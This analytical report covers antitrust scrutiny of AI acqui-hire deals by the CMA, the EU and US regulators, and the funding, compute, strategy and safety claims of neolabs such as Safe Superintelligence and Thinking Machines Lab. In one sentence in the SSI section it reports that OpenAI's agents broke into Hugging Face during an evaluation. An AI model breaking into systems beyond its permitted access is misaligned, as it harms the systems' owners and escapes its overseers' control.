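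The buyer also avoids the risk that a regulator will block the merger or attach conditions. In 2024 that risk seemed high. According to Albergotti, acquisitions of start-ups had tapered off while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was scrutinising large technology companies.

Another, more innocent reason is that the buyer may not want the rest of the company. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Legal liabilities are harder to avoid, since the families who sued Character.AI also sued Google.

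### The British decision

In September 2024 the CMA ruled that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, and cleared it. To classify the deal as a merger in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA had to show that Microsoft had taken over an "enterprise", which UK law defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business.

Microsoft said that it had only hired people. It argued that each employee had chosen individually, that no minimum number had to accept, and that Inflection still owned Pi and all of its technology. The CMA applied a test from a 2015 Supreme Court case, which asks whether the buyer got more than it could have got by hiring staff and buying equipment separately. It decided that Microsoft had, because the team arrived with shared know-how, established projects and experience of working together, and continued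 its consumer work inside Microsoft.

The CMA went further, saying that a team with relevant know-how could be an enterprise even if the buyer acquired nothing else. It reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so it soon loses its value without people who can develop it. This is a good answer to Microsoft's point about ownership, because Inflection kept its models but lost almost everyone who knew how to improve them.

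The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review, and Inflection's UK turnover was too small. The CMA therefore relied on a rule that covers mergers between companies that together supply at least 25 per cent of some product in the UK, provided that the merger increases their share. The companies' combined share of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 was 60 to 70 per cent, but the CMA reached that figure by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's own Copilot and Inflection's Pi had at most 5 per cent each, so a buyer without a partner like OpenAI might have escaped review.

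The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits, and its traffic barely grew in early 2024 while many rivals' traffic rose. Other developers could easily copy Pi's emotional style if users came to value it. None of the potential business customers that had looked at Inflection's models identified a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models.

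### Europe and the United States

The European Commission examined the Inflection deal too but took no decision. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) attributes this to rules on jurisdiction. The deal was below the EU's size thresholds, so the Commission could review it only if member states referred it. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the cancer-testing company Grail, that a state cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review itself. The states that had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal then withdrew their requests.

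The Commission has since encouraged member states that do have that power to refer such deals to it, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026). In April 2026 it published draft merger guidelines, which De Brauw (2026) expected it to adopt towards the end of the year. Mayer Brown thinks the guidelines will allow closer scrutiny of talent deals that remove young competitors. They also contain an "innovation shield", under which the Commission would in principle not object to certain deals involving small, innovative companies. Van Bael & Bellis expects this to make reviews of start-up deals smoother, in *European Commission issues new draft merger control guidelines, launches public consultation* (2026).

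In the United States, the FTC looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and sent Amazon questions about Adept in 2024. Neither inquiry has led to public enforcement. Large technology companies kept making similar deals, and the payments grew. In 2025, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.4 billion for a licence from Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, and hired its chief executive and several researchers. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. Mogin Law's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives reported values of $17 billion and about $20 billion for the deal.

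American officials became more critical of these deals in 2026. In January, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to check whether companies used them to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In February, several senators called the deals "de facto mergers". By June, the FTC had asked the public whether its notification rules adequately covered them, according to MLex (2026).

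The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid review of the Groq deal. Anonymous sources quoted in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* said the department could fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Mayer Brown wrote in late November 2026 that American authorities had not yet taken action against any acqui-hire.

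They may not need a new law to do so, because they can challenge a deal that harms competition even if nobody had to notify them of it. The Clayton Act, the main American merger law, forbids acquisitions of assets that may substantially lessen competition. According to The National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, David Wong argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that a start-up's staff and their know-how are assets under the Act. If a court agreed, American law would come close to the CMA's position. The authorities would still have to prove the harm, which the Inflection case suggests can be hard when the start-up is struggling.

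### Lost rivals or failed businesses

Critics argue that a large company can use these deals to remove a competitor before it becomes a serious threat. The start-up still exists legally, but Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with "acqui-hiring" in the tech sector* (2026) describes the companies left behind as often hollowed out, without the people or leadership to compete. Character.AI's decision to stop training models fits that description. Critics also respond to the CMA's finding that Inflection was weak by noting that small AI companies can grow very fast; an authority that judged Anthropic by its 2024 revenue, for example, would have badly underestimated it.

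FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that companies may hire talent mainly to keep it away from rivals. That doesn't seem to have happened in these three cases. Microsoft made Suleyman the head of its consumer AI division, Luan joined a team building new models at Amazon, and Shazeer went to work on Gemini.

The best argument in defence of these deals is the cost of developing frontier models. The three start-ups had raised about $2.1 billion in total, little more than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. When its founders left, Adept said it would concentrate on products it could sell to businesses instead of pursuing general intelligence. Amazon maintains that Adept decided to change direction before the two companies began dealing with each other. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions to Pi would probably not have paid for Inflection's models, because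 too few people used Pi.

Albergotti concludes more broadly that only the biggest companies could afford to pursue artificial general intelligence. xAI is a counterexample, since it raised enough money in 2024 to get close to the frontier in 2025, though perhaps only an independent developer with a founder as famous as Elon Musk could have raised that much.

Defenders also say that the deals help new companies form, because investors are more willing to fund a risky start-up if they can get their money out when it struggles. Character.AI's investors did well, while Adept's only got their money back. Venture capitalists need a few large gains to make up for their many failures, but getting their money back is still much better than losing everything. However, an ordinary takeover would also have paid the investors. The argument is therefore a reason for authorities to be lenient towards sales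 of start-ups, but not to let buyers avoid review by choosing a different contract.

The cost argument is the stronger of the two, and it suggests that blocking these deals would not have produced three more frontier developers.

The deals have not yet turned any of the buyers into a new frontier developer either. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon was among the eight developers near the record in August 2026, more than two years after they hired the teams. Google was already at the frontier when it hired Character.AI's founders, so they strengthened an existing leader.

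Critics may have a better case against the Groq deal, because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and Groq was selling an alternative to its chips for inference. But Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced that it was raising another $350 million, partly from Nvidia.

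## Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory without a product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) turned down the kind of exit that Inflection, Adept and Character.AI accepted. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, but SSI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused. SSI had raised about $3 billion by then. It has never sold a product or released a model or a research paper. It plans for its only product to be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks.

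### Founding, money and chips

Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to train neural networks on graphics chips. He later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. In November 2023 he and other board members dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left in May 2024. On 19 June he announced SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024).

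In a statement of a few paragraphs on the company's website, the founders of Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, with no product cycles to distract them. They did not describe their business model, but said it would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

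| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported) | NFDG, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global, SV Angel |
| April 2025 | $2 billion (reported) | $32 billion (reported) | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia and others |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

The 2024 amount and investors come from Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025). The two valuations come from *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reuters cites one unnamed source for Alphabet's and Nvidia's participation in the 2025 round, in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

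Published totals differ because nobody has confirmed the size of Nvidia's investment. Verdict cites Bloomberg for $5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg for "multiple billions" and puts SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion. The three rounds in the table add up to $8 billion, which is also *The Economist*'s total, according to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

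Gross co-founded SSI and was its first chief executive. He also ran the fund NFDG with the investor Nat Friedman. According to CTech, Meta hired both men after it failed to buy SSI. Gross left SSI on 29 June 2025, and Sutskever became chief executive and Levy became president. Sutskever later said that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta. SSI therefore kept its research team, whereas Microsoft had hired nearly everyone at Inflection.

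At first SSI relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia announced its investment and promised SSI access to Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI chips. SSI posted that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold in 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," it added.

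Nvidia says it invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to its research (NVIDIA, 2026). Since hardly anyone else outside SSI has seen that research, Nvidia's approval is some evidence that the research is serious. But Nvidia gains even if the research fails. It has won a well-known customer from Google, and SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) points out. Nvidia has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it does not need SSI in particular to succeed.

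### The launch that did not happen

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company was about to launch its first language model. Globes reported on 26 August that he expected the launch by early the following week.

Globes also relayed speculation that SSI had solved continual learning. An ordinary model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it can use a document within a conversation but retains nothing from it afterwards. A model with continual learning would adjust its parameters as it read, so it could learn a job over several months as a new employee does. This is difficult because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier, including from safety training.

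There is very little evidence that SSI has done this. Globes relied on unnamed experts and on a post in which an unnamed Toronto researcher claimed to have tried a remarkable model but did not name the company behind it.

As of 14 November, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) had found no model, product, paper or public demonstration from SSI, and no new post on the company's updates page since the Nvidia deal. It estimated a 5 per cent chance of any public release in 2026, down from 38 per cent in August.

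### How much computing the money buys

SSI has raised less in total than the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It could still afford a large training run. $8 billion would pay for 11 runs at $700 million each, the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. But if final runs make up a tenth of SSI's research compute, as Epoch estimated for OpenAI in 2024, $8 billion would cover the experiments and one run of about that size, with nothing left for salaries. Grok 4 was also well behind the record by the summer of 2026.

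SSI has not said how much compute it had before the Nvidia deal, so outsiders cannot tell what ten times as much would be. The money gives a rough idea of the maximum. Suppose SSI spends Nvidia's reported $5 billion on computing in one year, at $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent:

$5 billion ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 285,000 H100-equivalents

That is less than half of what xAI had at the end of 2025 and about a sixth of what OpenAI had. The real number could be higher if Vera Rubin chips do more work per dollar, or if a supplier lets SSI pay later. FutureSearch, which has no inside information either, expects SSI to have about 0.29 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

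SSI's compute would at least be growing faster than its competitors'. If SSI started with 1 per cent as much compute as OpenAI and grew tenfold in a year while OpenAI grew fourfold, as in 2025, it would end the year with 2.5 per cent as much.

### Sutskever's reply

Sutskever answered this objection in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion. He said that the leaders' budgets make the gap look larger than it is. Much of their compute goes to serving users, and they also need salespeople, as well as engineers and researchers to work on product features. They divide the rest among many projects, while SSI can concentrate on one.

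He is right that serving users takes a large share of the leaders' compute, but not enough to close the gap. About half of OpenAI's compute and a third of Anthropic's goes to serving users, so excluding it cuts the leaders' advantage by half at most. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10.6 billion for research and development alone, more than three times everything SSI had raised by the time of the interview.

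Sutskever also argued that progress now depends more on ideas. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when developers could reliably improve a model by adding data, parameters and compute. He thinks another age of research is beginning because the supply of data for pre-training is limited. In his view, making models a hundred times larger would help but not transform what they can do.

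He said the main weakness of current models is that they generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Developers train models the way the first student practises, on huge numbers of similar problems, and then find that the models make strange mistakes in ordinary work.

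Sutskever suggested that people learn faster partly because they can tell how they are doing before they finish. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may work on a problem for hours and find out only at the end whether its answer was right. A value function estimates partway through how well the model is doing. Similarly, a chess player who loses a queen can learn from the mistake at once, without finishing the game. Sutskever thinks emotions do a similar job for people. He said he had ideas for making models generalise better but could not discuss them because of competition, so nobody outside SSI can tell whether its method resembles this.

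He also pointed out that important ideas have not needed the largest computers. AlexNet's creators used two graphics chips, and the transformer's inventors used between eight and 64. He said that a laboratory needs enough compute to show that an idea works, and that SSI has enough.

History supports Sutskever's view of how researchers find ideas, but the laboratories that gained most from the transformer were those that could afford to train very large ones. He evidently accepts this, since he justified the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI's research was "worthy of scaling up". The leading laboratories have also kept improving since the interview, and in September 2026 Epoch's index was still rising at about 14 points a year. Some of that improvement came from better methods, so it does not refute him, but if SSI hoped its rivals would stall, they have not done so yet.

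### What would have to be true

For SSI to reach the frontier, roughly four things would have to go right:

- **A much more efficient method.** If OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents triple in 2026 and half of them go to research, it will have about 2.6 million for research by the end of the year, nine times the 285,000 that SSI might have by mid-2027. The compute needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.8 a year, so SSI's methods would have to be about two years ahead of OpenAI's.
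- **Success at a larger scale.** Many ideas that help small models stop helping larger ones. SSI will find out only by spending Nvidia's money.
- **A secret that lasts.** OpenAI showed the first of its reasoning models in September 2024, without explaining in detail how it had trained them, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Competitors could copy SSI's method just as quickly once they knew that it worked, and they have far more chips to run it on. They might also find it on their own.
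- **Patient investors.** SSI has no revenue, and if the method works it will want another, larger computer. xAI had Musk, a social network and eventually a rocket company to pay for its chips.

There is some precedent for a ninefold saving, since DeepSeek's updated R1 apparently matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the training compute. But DeepSeek was following other developers and may have learned from their models' outputs. SSI hopes to get ahead with an approach that nobody else is using, so it has less to copy.

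FutureSearch expects SSI to have a frontier-class model around April 2031. That date deserves little weight because the forecast relies on almost no evidence about SSI's research. FutureSearch also dates Sutskever's interview to July 2026, eight months too late, and so treats his old remarks as a recent change of mind. But it is probably right that outsiders would learn of such a model from leaks and expert judgements instead of a public test.

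### What SSI means by safe

When Sutskever founded SSI, he said he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* Trust and safety is what internet companies call content moderation. Nuclear engineers have a harder job because they must prevent accidents that would be catastrophic if they happened even once.

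SSI has said almost nothing about how it would do this. The technical problem is usually called alignment, which means making sure an AI system pursues the goals people intend. Sutskever told Patel that developers should aim for an AI that cares about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care only about humans, because the AI would be sentient itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such an AI might give humans very little weight. Sutskever conceded that caring about sentient life might not be the best criterion.

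The better-developed part of SSI's case is about commercial pressure, and Sutskever's own experience supports it. In July 2023 OpenAI put him and the researcher Jan Leike in charge of a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, but people familiar with the team later said it never received close to that much. Leike resigned just after Sutskever, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. A company with no products cannot take chips from its safety researchers to serve customers, or release a model before finishing the safety report, as xAI did with Grok 4.

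But investors and competitors can also create pressure. Investors have put about $8 billion into SSI and will want a return. According to Globes, which names no source, some of them may already be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. *OpenAI cofounder raises $1 billion for his OpenAI rival* noted in 2024 that one of the first investors, Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed California's AI safety bill. If Sutskever thought another company was about to build an unsafe superintelligence, he would have a strong reason to hurry even with nothing to sell.

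SSI depends even more than OpenAI on one person's judgement, and its website does not describe a board, trust or charter that could hold the company to its plan. OpenAI had a non-profit board with the power to dismiss its chief executive, but Sutskever saw that this power had little effect once employees and investors took Altman's side.

### The straight shot and learning from release

Sutskever called his plan a "straight shot" to superintelligence, meaning the company would not release weaker models on the way. OpenAI and Anthropic release a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and learn from what goes wrong.

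Patel argued to him for gradual release. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became much safer over the decades, Patel said, mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could not think of another field in which engineers had made something safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. A laboratory that releases only its final product gets no such practice, and its first serious mistake could involve a system that nobody can stop.

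By then Sutskever had become less sure of his plan. Asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot, he said "maybe". He liked being free of daily competition, but said he might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and because he saw great value in people seeing powerful AI in the world. He argued that reading essays about a future AI affects people much less than using one. He now put more weight on releasing AI early and gradually, and said that even a straight shot would end with a gradual release.

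That answers part of the objection. If SSI starts its gradual release with a system already close to superintelligence, it will have skipped the stage at which mistakes do little harm. Sutskever also expects a superintelligence to learn much of what it knows after release. He compares it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who has not yet learned any profession, and copies of it would learn different jobs across the economy. This would make testing harder, because a developer can expect a fixed model to behave after release much as it did in tests, but a model that keeps learning may change.

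SSI can learn something from other companies' releases by reading about their failures. Those lessons are more useful the more its system resembles theirs, and SSI says it is doing something different.

A model that is kept private can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an evaluation, not while working for a customer. SSI will also have to test any very capable system it trains, and it has only about 50 employees to notice when something goes wrong.

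### Secrecy

The best argument for SSI's secrecy is that competitors cannot copy or distil a model they have never seen. If SSI has found a much more efficient way to build powerful AI, publishing it would let everyone else move faster, including developers who care less about safety. Sutskever has thought this way since at least January 2016, when he told Musk and OpenAI's other founders, in an email that OpenAI later published, that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI.

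SSI could publish a safety framework without revealing how its models work, so the same reasoning does not apply to one. In such a framework, a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what results would make it stop. SSI claims that its safety "always remains ahead" of its capabilities, but it has not said how it measures either. Even xAI's weak framework contains numbers that an outsider can check. The Future of Life Institute did not grade SSI in its December 2025 index, and it would have had very little material to assess. Whether the law requires SSI to publish a framework depends mainly on how much compute it uses.

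Secrecy also makes it harder for other developers to decide how careful they can be without falling behind. In November 2026 OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI has a commercial interest in slowing its competitors, but the difficulty is real. If SSI says nothing, its rivals may assume that it is close to success and speed up, or ignore it and be surprised.

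Some critics think SSI should not be trying to build superintelligence at all. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. They believe such a system would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that a developer's good intentions would not help if it did not know how to give the system the right ones. Sutskever takes the danger seriously, and signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

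Sutskever would presumably answer that SSI does not use today's methods. Nvidia's announcement describes a new research direction towards a "robustly aligned" AI. If that description is accurate, the argument in *The Problem* applies less strongly to SSI than to OpenAI or Anthropic, but SSI has given nobody a way to check it. FutureSearch says Sutskever has not ruled out publishing safety work while keeping the rest of SSI's research private. Publishing safety work would be the most useful thing SSI could do for other laboratories, but it has not done so in two and a half years.

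### Whether safer entrants make the field safer

SSI is at least the third laboratory started partly because its founders did not trust the existing ones with such a dangerous technology. Sutskever also helped start the first, OpenAI, in 2015. He, Altman, Musk, Brockman and others set it up as a non-profit, partly because they worried that Google would control advanced AI. They wrote that their research would be "free from financial obligations", which would let them focus on benefiting people. SSI made much the same promise in its founding statement.

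The cost of compute ended that arrangement. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI began selling access to its models the following year, and by 2025 it was a for-profit company. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing models without the necessary safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

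Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that researchers need access to the most capable models to learn how to make such models safe, and that a careful company at the frontier could influence how others behave. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. It has since promised to spend $895 billion, mostly on compute.

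People who defend such entrants argue that somebody was going to build frontier models anyway, so it is better if some of the builders are worried about them. They also point to the practices that have spread from these companies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its own version three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month 16 companies, including xAI and Meta, promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish similar frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI also shared the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, though it was only a C+.

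Critics reply that the developers who worried about AI's dangers did much of the racing, since OpenAI and Anthropic made 18 of the 23 record-holders on Epoch's index. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer a public rival to ChatGPT until OpenAI's success alarmed it. Each new company also gives the next founders the same excuse to start their own. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI, and Sutskever set up his own laboratory instead of joining Anthropic. OpenAI foresaw this problem and promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. It has never done so, and the companies now compete for the same chips, staff and customers.

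Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI. The critics are more convincing about speed, and the defenders about safety practices. ChatGPT's success plainly changed what Google and investors did, and other developers followed Anthropic's safety practices within months. The most important question is whether those practices do enough good to make up for the lost time, and people's answers will depend on how dangerous they think AI is.

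SSI takes no customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it gives them little commercial reason to hurry. It has also published no safety methods or policies for them to adopt. Its main effect on the field so far has probably been to show other well-known researchers that they can raise billions without a product.

This balance would change quickly if SSI's research worked. Competitors would learn that a small laboratory had found a better method, and they would have a strong incentive to look for it. SSI would have to choose between sharing its safety work with them and trying to stay ahead alone. If it stayed ahead, about 50 people and their investors would control the most powerful technology in the world. SSI has not said who would have a say in how they used it.

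## Thinking Machines Lab and the other new research laboratories

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues in February 2025. Her plan was more commercial than Sutskever's, and the company now sells a service and publishes its own models. The press calls such new, research-led AI laboratories neolabs. They usually have well-known founders and raise funding before they have a product, and dozens have started in the past few years.

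### Tinker and Inkling

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the company's value before the investment, while articles that value it at $12 billion include the new money. Investors therefore got about a sixth of a company that was a few months old. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and the chip companies Nvidia and AMD took part, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*.

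Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Murati argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks. Her own company fits poorly with that argument, because she reportedly has enough votes on its board to overrule all the other directors.

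Thinking Machines Lab's first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025 as a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further so that it does a particular job better. The customer picks an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and supplies either examples with correct answers or tasks for reinforcement learning. The company runs the training on its own chips. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* notes that customers still need a lot of expertise, and that early users included researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley.

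Tinker leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation. Suppose one part of a model is a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, or about 16.8 million. The method adds two thin grids of 4,096 × 32, which are multiplied to give a correction to the big one. Together, the thin grids contain 262,144 parameters, 1.6 per cent as many as the big one. Many customers can share one copy of the large model, each with their own small addition, which makes the service cheaper to run.

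This business needs good open-weight models, but not a frontier model. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that may stop publishing them. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its own open-weight model, Inkling. According to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, it is a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and is about the size of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed".

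Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last phase of Inkling's training used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could do this without using the kind of fraudulent accounts Anthropic complained about. But the American start-up was far from leading, since it was learning from a Chinese company that was itself behind the leading developers.

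In November Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. It came third, behind two Claude models, in a test that simulates a company's daily work, according to DonanımHaber's *Eski OpenAI yöneticisinden yeni yapay zekâ*. Thinking Machines also reported an experiment in which Inkling 2 Small used Tinker to train a much smaller model to forecast things like the weather and visits to Wikipedia pages. The smaller model's performance more than doubled in four and a half hours, at a cost of $426.

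### A gigawatt and a $40 billion valuation

In March 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed amount in Thinking Machines, which agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips, starting in 2027. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later, so one gigawatt would put Thinking Machines in the range of what a frontier developer recently had.

Thinking Machines Lab can't afford to build a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Renting is more realistic. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 for an average of roughly 1.25 gigawatts, which suggests that renting one gigawatt costs about $13 billion a year.

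Thinking Machines has been trying to raise more money since late 2025, when it hoped for a valuation of $50 billion. By September 2026 it was discussing raising $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. In November, *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) cited a *Business Insider* report that the venture fund Accel was leading a $5 billion round that valued the company at $40 billion before the investment. The deal was close to completion, and both companies declined to comment. At OpenAI's 2025 prices, $5 billion would rent a gigawatt of computing capacity for less than five months.

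### The competition for researchers

The company's valuation was set to more than triple even though many of the people its investors had backed were leaving. Meta tried to hire several employees in the summer of 2025, and all of them refused at first, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered one of them, co-founder Andrew Tulloch, a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description that Meta disputed. Tulloch joined Meta in October.

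In January 2026, Thinking Machines dismissed its chief technology officer and co-founder, Barret Zoph. He returned to OpenAI, as did co-founder Luke Metz and researcher Sam Schoenholz. The company lost five employees in a week, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports that Metz had moved to Meta by August. By November, a third of the Thinking Machines team had left, according to Стаценко (2026), in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

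Few people have trained a frontier model, and it is hard to learn how outside the companies that do it. Universities don't have the chips, and the leading developers no longer publish their methods in detail. California, where most of these companies are based, enforces almost no contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a rival can hire someone who knows what worked and have them start almost immediately.

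The heads of the largest technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire AI experts, according to Low (2026). Such offers are easier to justify given how much these companies spend on compute. If a researcher's ideas made OpenAI's $50 billion of compute for 2026 1 per cent more productive, they would be worth $500 million a year to OpenAI. The same ideas would be worth $20 million a year to a laboratory that spends $2 billion. Researchers are worth most to the companies with the most compute, so the leaders can usually outbid a newcomer.

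A start-up can offer ownership instead. A 0.5 per cent stake in Thinking Machines was worth $60 million on paper at the $12 billion valuation, and would be worth $200 million at $40 billion if later rounds had not diluted it. But shares in a private company are hard to sell and may end up worthless. In March 2026 Thinking Machines advertised for someone to redesign how it grants shares to employees, according to a *Business Insider* article reposted by newscontroller (2026).

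Thinking Machines recruits aggressively too. Carina Hong, who runs the start-up Axiom Math, said Thinking Machines tries to poach most of her researchers. Murati replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, whom she had hired after he left Meta. Radical Ventures, a fund that invests in neolabs, thinks ordinary AI start-ups suffer most, because they can't match the large companies' pay or the neolabs' research focus.

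### How many neolabs there are

According to Singh, *The Economist* counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent, or at most ten, had released a commercial offering. Just over half had published code, often only as a research demonstration.

SSI's $8 billion and Thinking Machines' $2 billion make up more than 40 per cent of the money. The other 27 have an average of about $480 million each, which would not pay for one training run the size of Grok 4's.

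Other counts are higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives more than 40 laboratories and $40 billion over three years. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a blog post, lists 12 laboratories that had raised more than $29 billion without selling anything, but $16.2 billion of that went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. *The Economist* must have left out at least some of Prometheus's money, because Prometheus, SSI and Thinking Machines alone had raised more than $23 billion between them.

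The neolabs have much less money than the leaders. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised $242.6 billion, about 80 per cent of the total raised by the 50 private companies on *Forbes*'s annual AI list, according to Philenews' *Αυτές είναι οι 50 πιο επιδραστικές εταιρείες Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στον κόσμο*.

The table below leaves out SSI and Thinking Machines. The amounts for Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs come from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, and the amount for Discovery Loop comes from Inc. Russia. The amounts for Reflection AI, Ineffable Intelligence, Humans& and Periodic Labs come from press reports of single funding rounds, so these companies may have raised more in total.

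| Laboratory | Founders include | Raised | Aim | Large general models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos, Vik Bajaj | $16.2 billion | AI for engineering and manufacturing | Apparently not |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | $2 billion | American open-weight models | Yes |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Quoc Le | $1.2 billion | AI that runs its own research | None released |
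| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector | $1.2 billion | Training with far less data and compute | None released |
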